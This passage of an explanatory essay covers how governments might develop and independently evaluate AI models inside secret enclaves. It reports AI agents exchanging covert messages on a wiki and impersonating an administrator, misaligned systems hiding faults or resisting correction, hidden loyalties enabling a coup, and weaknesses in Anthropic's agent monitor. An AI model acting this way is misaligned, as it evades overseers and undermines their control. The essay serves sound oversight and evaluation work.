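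The greater harm to safety may be the effect on other suppliers. Everyone involved, including Amodei and the California judge, agrees that the Pentagon may choose a different company, but labelling the old one a security risk goes further. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that Anthropic's replacement would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary where Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. If the ruling stands, a company that discovers its model is unfit for some military task has a reason to keep quiet. An enclave already shuts out most people who could raise such a concern, so it especially needs its supplier to be willing to speak up.

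The policy now extends beyond the Pentagon. On 5 June, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House.

### A few dozen people in charge

A government that no longer depends on foreign suppliers or reluctant companies still has to control its model. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that secrecy makes this much harder. He was writing about future artificial general intelligence (AGI), mainly about companies that develop it in secret with the White House's knowledge.

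Kokotajlo guesses that the public usually hears about a new ability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen this delay because they will fear a public backlash, faster rivals and being shut down. He also expects them to want the president's support, because the White House might shut the project down if it learned of it from a whistleblower, while a president who already knew would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

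Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the AI could be trusted. An equally small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. These decision-makers might also have to decide whether the AI should obey the company or the government if the two disagreed, or whether to pay for a slow retraining that would make its thoughts easier to monitor. They would hesitate to consult outside experts, since each one could leak information.

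Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is an AI that has the wrong goals but that this group believes is safe. Some faults stay visible until somebody fixes them, but others lead the system to hide them or resist correction. Once a system is more capable than its overseers, one such fault could cause a catastrophe, and he expects hurried development to produce at least a few.

Even if the AI did what its makers wanted, the same few people would have enormous power. They could use it to take over the government. Less dramatically, they might ask the AI how to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they had made along the way.

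Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy. He thought openness would set off an intense race, won by whoever neglected safety or used AI most aggressively to seize power. He now believes that rivals are racing about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will find out what American projects are doing even if the American public doesn't. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

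Kokotajlo proposes being open about a project without giving away the weights. A developer would let at least ten thousand outside researchers use every model it still uses internally, under heavy monitoring, to look for faults and do alignment research. It would also publish its best internal test scores and its argument that the models are safe, and let its employees criticise that argument in public without asking permission. If "a few dozen" means 50, ten thousand researchers would be 200 times as many people. Kokotajlo himself estimates 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower. He concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions and that some dangerous people would learn things sooner.

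Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in this forecast. The argument applies fully to a frontier model that a state trained in secret from the start, but much less to o3 at Los Alamos. Thousands of outsiders could already test o3 when Los Alamos installed it, so no small group had to judge the model alone.

It would be hard to give the ten thousand researchers access to such a model. If the model had been trained on intelligence reports, an agency would have to offer them a version without that training. The arrangement would also be vulnerable to an order like the one in June, which would cut off every foreign researcher at once. And the researchers would have only black-box access to the model.

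### One Western project or several?

A government could go further than isolating one model and merge all the leading Western developers into a single project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. A single project differs from an enclave, which can exist while private companies continue their own work, as the one at the weapons laboratories does. But a single project would probably be closely tied to the US government and its security rules, so it would raise many of the same questions.

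Merging the projects would reduce racing among Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the merged project could still compete with each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because companies examine each other's products and want to look more responsible than their rivals.

Merging American AI projects could widen or narrow the United States' lead over China. Pooling computing power might give the United States a bigger lead, which it could use to slow down later, when caution mattered most. But China might merge its own projects in response. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project, and China might try to slow it further, for example by blockading Taiwan. If leaders had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it politically harder to pause.

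It is uncertain whether a single project would be more secure than several. It has fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it is also a more attractive target, so attacks could be more serious and start earlier. If it grew big enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. The government could also provide or require strong security at separate companies.

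A single AI project with no Western competitor would face fewer outsiders with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best AI to anyone else, and it would be harder to separate from the government. Hadshar and Davidson think this raises the risk of a coup, partly because it would be easier to build hidden loyalties into the AI without anyone noticing. Checks and balances could help, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them.

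They tentatively conclude that centralising would do more harm than good. They say they could be wrong if, for instance, only a single project could achieve good enough security, or if China sped up less than they expect. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who thinks it is much higher could reasonably weigh the trade-off differently. They are more confident that setting up either arrangement well matters more than the number of projects. One good version would be a central project that only trains and safety-tests models, and must share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that adapt and sell them.

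### Could secrecy make a race safer?

The strongest theoretical argument for secrecy, which Kokotajlo gave up, is that knowing about rivals' progress makes developers take more risks. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked it out mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e measures enmity between teams, and when it is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

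Suppose e is 1, and both teams know that the leader is ahead by 0.3 in capability. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by choosing anything below 0.2. To prevent the second team from winning at any safety level, the leader has to cut its own to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the teams knew nothing about either team's capability, neither could tell whether reducing safety would change the result, and both would choose more safety.

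The table gives the winning team's safety level (at most 1) and the average chance of disaster in two examples, each with two teams. In the first, μ is 2 and e is 1. In the second, μ is 1 and e is 0.5, so skill varies less and losing to a rival is half as bad as a disaster.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster, first example | Chance of disaster, second example |
|---|---|---|---|
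| Nothing, not even their own capability | μ / (ne) | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | c / (ne − e + 1) | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | Lead over the second team / e | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. Complete ignorance is always safest in their model, but real developers know their own progress, so the useful comparison for an enclave is between the last two rows. In the first example, keeping capabilities secret lowers the risk of disaster from 42% to 33%. In the second, it raises the risk to 56%, because a leader that can't see its lead keeps hurrying when it could have relaxed. Secrecy therefore lowers the risk in the model only in some races, mainly those where skill matters a lot and the teams dread losing.

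The result also depends on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that teams know the true odds, that safety depends only on how much speed a team gives up, and that no team learns from another's mistakes. In reality, Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models because OpenAI had announced one, which made Anthropic safer without changing how hard it raced.

Real teams can also be badly wrong about the odds. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the early Manhattan Project, although Germany had given up on a full-scale effort in 1942. The Americans found good evidence of this only in late 1944, so German secrecy kept them hurrying for two years. But when the news came, one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos, and the others carried on without slowing down. This fits Kokotajlo's view that once a race has started, information about rivals changes less than the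 model implies.

In a related objection, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that developers can sometimes agree not to cut corners, but each is more likely to keep such an agreement if it trusts the others to keep it too. That trust is hard to build when developers can't see what the others are doing.

Bostrom later argued, in a 2017 paper on openness in AI development, that sharing source code, scientific results and possibly information about capabilities could make a race closer, but that openness about safety measures and goals was probably good. On this view, a state that fears a race has a reason to hide how capable its model is, but much less reason to hide how it tests the model or what went wrong when a test failed.

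## Can an enclave be checked without being opened?

A state can let someone check how safely its model behaves without disclosing how capable it is, as long as the findings don't reveal the secrets. Some proposals would let vetted outsiders into the enclave, while others would keep them out and pass something less sensitive across the air gap, such as a tool, a stand-in model or an edited report. There is little public information about any of these arrangements in national enclaves, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary AI companies and older secret programmes.

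### Outsiders with an employee's access

In an embedded assessment, an independent evaluator works in the developer's offices with roughly the same access as an employee, using internal systems, reading documents and questioning staff. METR carried out the first one at a frontier AI company in March 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

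This was one person examining part of one system. But the monitoring system exists only inside Anthropic, so the many people who probe Claude from outside could not have tested it. An agency's monitoring, permissions and network are also specific to its site, so a tester has to go there to attack them.

An embedded assessment gives the agency an independent judgement, but it involves fewer and less varied testers than a public model gets. It also weakens security somewhat, because people on site come across secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated projects and limiting what they take home. An enclave already applies most of these measures to its own staff.

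Working on site doesn't guarantee full access: during the six days at OpenAI, the investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues therefore want developers to agree in advance to show evaluators what comparable employees see, and to give a specific reason for any refusal. They also want assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Serious concerns would go to the company's board and, if that failed, to a government body. In an enclave the developer is the government, so that last step makes less sense, and concerns would have to go to another branch, such as a committee of Congress.

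The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded assessments. No agency with an enclave has publicly made the same commitment, although the US government requires something similar of nuclear power plants, which must give its nuclear regulator's inspectors free office space and the same access as regular employees.

### What METR saw and readers did not

METR returned to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), about two and a half full-time people worked on the study, holding some fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR had unusually deep access, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it lacked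 unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Different ways of analysing the test scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Readers can't fully see why METR settled on two because, according to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

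The missing evidence matters more because, as METR says, much of it had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently, but no other expert outside Anthropic can examine it.

Anthropic's August risk report, which has a public and a private version, shows what readers of the public one lose. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence wasn't false, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks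 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Elected representatives could not see the evidence either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that even a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private.

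An evaluator in an enclave would face stricter legal limits than METR did, but an enclave could have one advantage, since the intelligence committees in Congress can read classified reports. The evaluator could also adopt the safeguards METR negotiated, which at least let readers know how much they are taking on trust. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

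Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the OpenAI incident, thinks trust is a poor basis for this kind of judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so auditors have no agreed standard to apply. If she is right, secret checks should work best on narrow factual claims, such as whether the monitor covers every agent, where a cleared evaluator's word is worth a lot. Their word is worth less on whether the model is safe, because other experts would need to debate the evidence.

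### Giving testers only what they need

An agency can limit the risk by giving each evaluator only the access that a particular test requires. The British think tank RUSI worked out how to do this for companies' closed models, with funding from Google and advice from 39 experts. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate how much each kind of access contributes to each of several dangers. These are some of the ratings:

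| What the tester gets | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests and reading answers | Medium | Not applicable | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | Not applicable | Low | High |

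Even sending requests carries some risk of theft, because a thief can train an imitation on a large number of the model's answers. The last row is a warning to testers, because an attacker can use a list of a model's faults to decide where to start.

An agency could use the table to plan an evaluator's visit. An evaluator can test whether fine-tuning has weakened refusals by sending the model requests, without seeing the intelligence reports in the training data. Looking for a backdoor requires reading the model's internals, but the evaluator can do this in a room that no files leave. An evaluator who needs to alter the model can work on a spare copy that the agency deletes afterwards. This removes the risk of tampering, but not the risk of theft.

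Hurel and colleagues also propose precautions for every kind of access, such as logging each session and having evaluators' passwords expire automatically. Many of these are ordinary security practice. The ratings are less well established, since Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and left out government evaluators and open-weight models. The study also dealt with trade secrets. A company whose training data is exposed may lose its lead over a competitor, but exposing an intelligence agency's data could get an informant killed, so an enclave would need to give training data exposure a higher rating.

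### Hardware that keeps both sides' secrets

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If an agency sees the questions, it can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model's next score will mean little. Questions about weapons may also be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call protecting both sides' secrets "mutual privacy" and argue that existing methods neglect the evaluator's side.

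They define the problem with sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same things with the roles reversed. There is a mutual privacy problem when both pairs overlap:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Suppose an agency wants to keep its model's weights secret and an evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret. To run the test itself, the evaluator would need the weights, and the agency would need the questions. So one side has to share what it wants to hide, or they need a third place to run the test.

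Special hardware can provide that place. Some chips can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents stay encrypted even from the person who runs the machine. The test would go as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a program that puts the questions to the model and outputs only a score.
2. The chip produces a signed statement of exactly which program it is running, and both sides check it.
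3. The agency sends in its weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, each encrypted so that only the protected area can read them.
4. The program runs, the score comes out, and the chip erases the rest.

The chip can also output a fingerprint of the weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters the model. The evaluator can then confirm that analysts are using the model that was tested. Bucknall and colleagues warn that an owner might otherwise submit one version for testing and deploy another.

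OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried the idea with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using the old public model GPT-2 and public biology questions in place of real secrets. Los Alamos demonstrated something similar for nuclear inspections in August 2000, when it showed a Russian delegation a device that measured a plutonium weapon component inside a closed container. The device checked properties such as the mass and age of the plutonium but displayed only red and green lights, so the Russians learned nothing about the design. Negotiators never wrote it into an arms treaty. One difficulty was that the inspectors had to trust that the lights were accurate, while the hosts had to trust that the device leaked nothing, and neither side wanted the other to be the last to look inside the device.

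AI chips raise the same difficulty. Both sides must trust the manufacturer, and current chips aren't built to resist someone who can take them apart, as an agency could. The method also works only for tests written in advance. An evaluator who receives only a score of 94% can't find out why the model failed the rest, whereas METR's employee at Anthropic could investigate anything that looked odd.

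### An unclassified twin

An agency could also train a second model for outsiders to test, using the same base model and training method but unclassified documents of a similar kind. Hundreds of people could then attack it, publish what they found and compare notes, which neither embedded evaluators nor secure hardware allows. If an enclave runs a finished commercial model, outsiders can already test the public version this way.

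Lawrence Livermore has long done something similar with software. It published LULESH, a small program that does a simplified version of the shock-wave calculations in its much larger codes, so that universities and chip makers can improve their machines without seeing those codes. No agency has announced a twin of a secret language model. But the Pentagon planned to train models on unclassified data before it used classified data, so it may end up with a rough twin.

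A twin can reveal faults in the base model and the training method. It can't show which secrets the real model has memorised, whether an adversary planted poisoned messages in the intercepted data, or how an agent would behave with the real network's permissions. It may also be a poor guide to the real model's refusals, because Cao and colleagues found that some training data weakens refusals much more than other data does.

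Publishing the twin creates a small security risk. An adversary could use it to learn what kind of work the agency wants done and to practise attacks, since a hidden instruction that hijacks the twin has a fair chance of hijacking the original too. The agency could reduce this risk by letting outsiders use the twin on a monitored server instead of publishing its weights.

Outsiders' tests of the twin become much more useful if cleared staff repeat them inside the enclave. When an outsider finds a fault in the twin, the test goes in through the data diode, the staff run it on the real model, and an official approves the release of only a "yes" or "no" on whether the real model has the same fault. After fifty such tests, outsiders would have a fair idea of how well the twin predicts the real model. The answers are sensitive while a fault remains, so the agency might release them in a batch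 after making repairs.

### Incident reports without the secrets

Intelligence agencies already know how to remove secrets from a report. They often divide it with a "tear line". The full account goes above the line, and a version for people with lower or no clearance goes below it. The US Air Force uses two separate boards after a serious crash. One investigates in confidence so that crews will speak freely, and the other produces an account that the public can usually read.

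A report of an AI incident can leave out the secret details and still be useful. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes OpenAI agents that used an old German-language wiki to exchange messages. Some edited it under a name that looked like the administrator's but had a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. If this had happened on a classified network, an agency could have reported that agents left messages on a shared page and imitated an administrator with a lookalike letter. Other developers could then search their logs for the same behavior without knowing which network it was, what was on the page or what the agents were working on.

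The report would make up for part of what other developers lose, but they couldn't check it or ask for the transcripts. Moody adds that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for months before disclosing it, so even an organisation free to publish may wait. An agency would need a deadline for publishing, and someone other than the managers responsible for the incident would need to decide what to remove from the report.

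METR has tested a way of dividing that job. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI private reports on their own models. Each company could decide which non-public evidence METR could publish, but could not edit the public report. A cleared evaluator could make the same arrangement with an agency. The evaluator would write the unclassified version, and officials could remove secrets but not rewrite the conclusions.

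Each report still gives an adversary a little information, and several together may reveal more than any one alone. Delaying the reports helps, as does combining reports from different agencies so that readers can't tell where each incident happened.

### A standing route for tools

Much of the delay in importing research tools comes from treating each one as a new case. An agency could have a permanent team outside the enclave maintain a list of approved tools, such as TransformerLens and AISI's published tests. The team would collect each new version with its dependencies, scan it, try it on a public model and send it through the data diode on a fixed schedule. The approving official would review the process once and after that review only exceptions.

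The Pentagon already has most of what this would require. Its Iron Bank stores software packages that staff have scanned and hardened for military use, and the Army has automated approval checks. Neither was designed for interpretability, but adding research tools to an existing store should be much easier than starting one.

A regular import route also helps saboteurs, because they know what will travel along it. In 2024, somebody who had spent more than two years earning a volunteer programmer's trust hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. A Microsoft engineer found it about five weeks after its release, because logging in to a computer took half a second longer than it should have. An enclave that imported every new version on release day would have let the backdoor in. A two-month delay would have kept it out, but delaying a security patch that long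 leaves the old flaw open. The agency could wait before importing new features and have people examine urgent patches, which is slower than automation but far quicker than a full approval.

### Testers from allied governments

Testers from an allied institute could be more independent than an agency's own, since nobody in the agency controls their budget or careers. They would also bring in some of the expertise that nationality rules exclude. For an American enclave, the obvious candidate is the UK AI Security Institute.

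Nuclear weapons research is highly secret, but American and British weapons scientists exchange designs and visit each other's laboratories under a 1958 agreement. A similar agreement for AI would let British testers with British clearances examine a model at Los Alamos or send tests for American staff to run. The United States would have to trust British vetting, and Britain would presumably want American testers to have the same rights in its own enclaves.

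No allied institute has publicly tested a model in another country's enclave. Even access to commercial models depends on goodwill, as the Mythos 5.1 episode showed. In December the British government told Parliament in a written answer, *USA: Anthropic* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), that its institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". It did not say that the institute tests all of them. Although a treaty would take longer to arrange than a voluntary agreement, a company or a White House official couldn't end it by email.

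### When is access worth the risk of theft?

A simple calculation with invented numbers helps in deciding which of these arrangements to accept. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having a serious flaw, and letting outside evaluators in raises the chance of catching the flaw by 10 percentage points but adds 0.1 points to the chance that somebody steals the model. If the agency fixes whatever the evaluators catch, access lowers the chance that a serious flaw remains by 0.5 points (5% × 10%). That is five times the added risk of theft, so access is worthwhile unless a theft would do more than five times as much harm as the flaw.

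The table changes one input at a time.

| Chance of a serious flaw | Extra chance of catching it | Extra chance of theft | Flaw risk removed | Access pays unless theft is more harmful by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 points | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 5 |
| 20% | 10 points | 0.1 points | 2 points | 20 |
| 1% | 10 points | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | 1 |
| 5% | 30 points | 0.1 points | 1.5 points | 15 |
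| 5% | 2 points | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | 1 |
| 5% | 10 points | 0.02 points | 0.5 points | 25 |
| 5% | 10 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 1 |

The figures in the last column double if either the chance of a flaw or the chance of catching it doubles. They halve if the risk of theft doubles, or if the agency fixes only half of what evaluators find.

Outsiders have already tested the public version of o3, so extra evaluators at Los Alamos might add only 2 points. But a theft of o3 would also do less additional harm, because OpenAI has other copies. A model that an agency has fine-tuned on secret reports is more likely to have undiscovered flaws, which favours access, but its theft would be much worse because the weights may contain the names of informants. For that model, the calculation needs a judgment of how bad each outcome would be.

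Comparing arrangements can still help, though. Suppose an unclassified twin raises the chance of catching the flaw by 4 points, which lowers flaw risk by 0.2 points, and adds 0.01 points of theft risk. The twin is then worth building unless theft would be more than 20 times as harmful as the flaw. Suppose adding embedded evaluators brings the total gain in detection to 10 points and the total added theft risk to 0.1 points. This second step lowers flaw risk by another 0.3 points and raises theft risk by another 0.09 points, so it is worthwhile only if theft would be less than about 3.3 times as harmful. An agency that thinks theft would be ten times as harmful should therefore build the twin but not add the evaluators.

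### "Every added person is a lasting risk"

A security official could object that the calculation treats access as a single event. Evaluators keep what they have learned after they leave, and access granted for one purpose tends to continue and be used for others. Britain had vetted Klaus Fuchs and the other scientists it sent to Los Alamos in 1944, but Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. In RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, experts also stressed that outside access creates major security concerns.

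The objection can change the answer. If the 0.1 points of theft risk recurs every year for ten years, it adds up to about 1 point. A single assessment that removes 0.5 points of flaw risk is then worthwhile only if theft is less than half as harmful as the flaw. But new models arrive every few months. If the same evaluators check one comparable new model each year, they remove about 5 points of flaw risk over the decade, and their work is again worthwhile as long as theft is less than five times as harmful as a flaw. This supports using a small permanent team rather than a series of short visits by different people.

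The risk that evaluators add also depends on how many people already have access. Five evaluators are a 10% increase if 50 people can reach the weights, but 0.1% if 5,000 can. An agency that admits suppliers' engineers and maintenance contractors will find it hard to argue that five safety testers are too many. Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns not stand in the way of safety-critical evaluation. That is too strong as a general rule for an enclave, where a leak can get people killed. However, a twin, a tool route and edited incident reports put no extra people near the weights.

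The objection also overlooks that evaluators can make theft less likely. METR's employee spent three weeks finding weaknesses in the system that monitors Anthropic's agents, and an agent that can evade that system could also help someone steal the weights. If an evaluator's findings reduce the chance of theft by more than the evaluator's presence increases it, security alone justifies letting the evaluator in.
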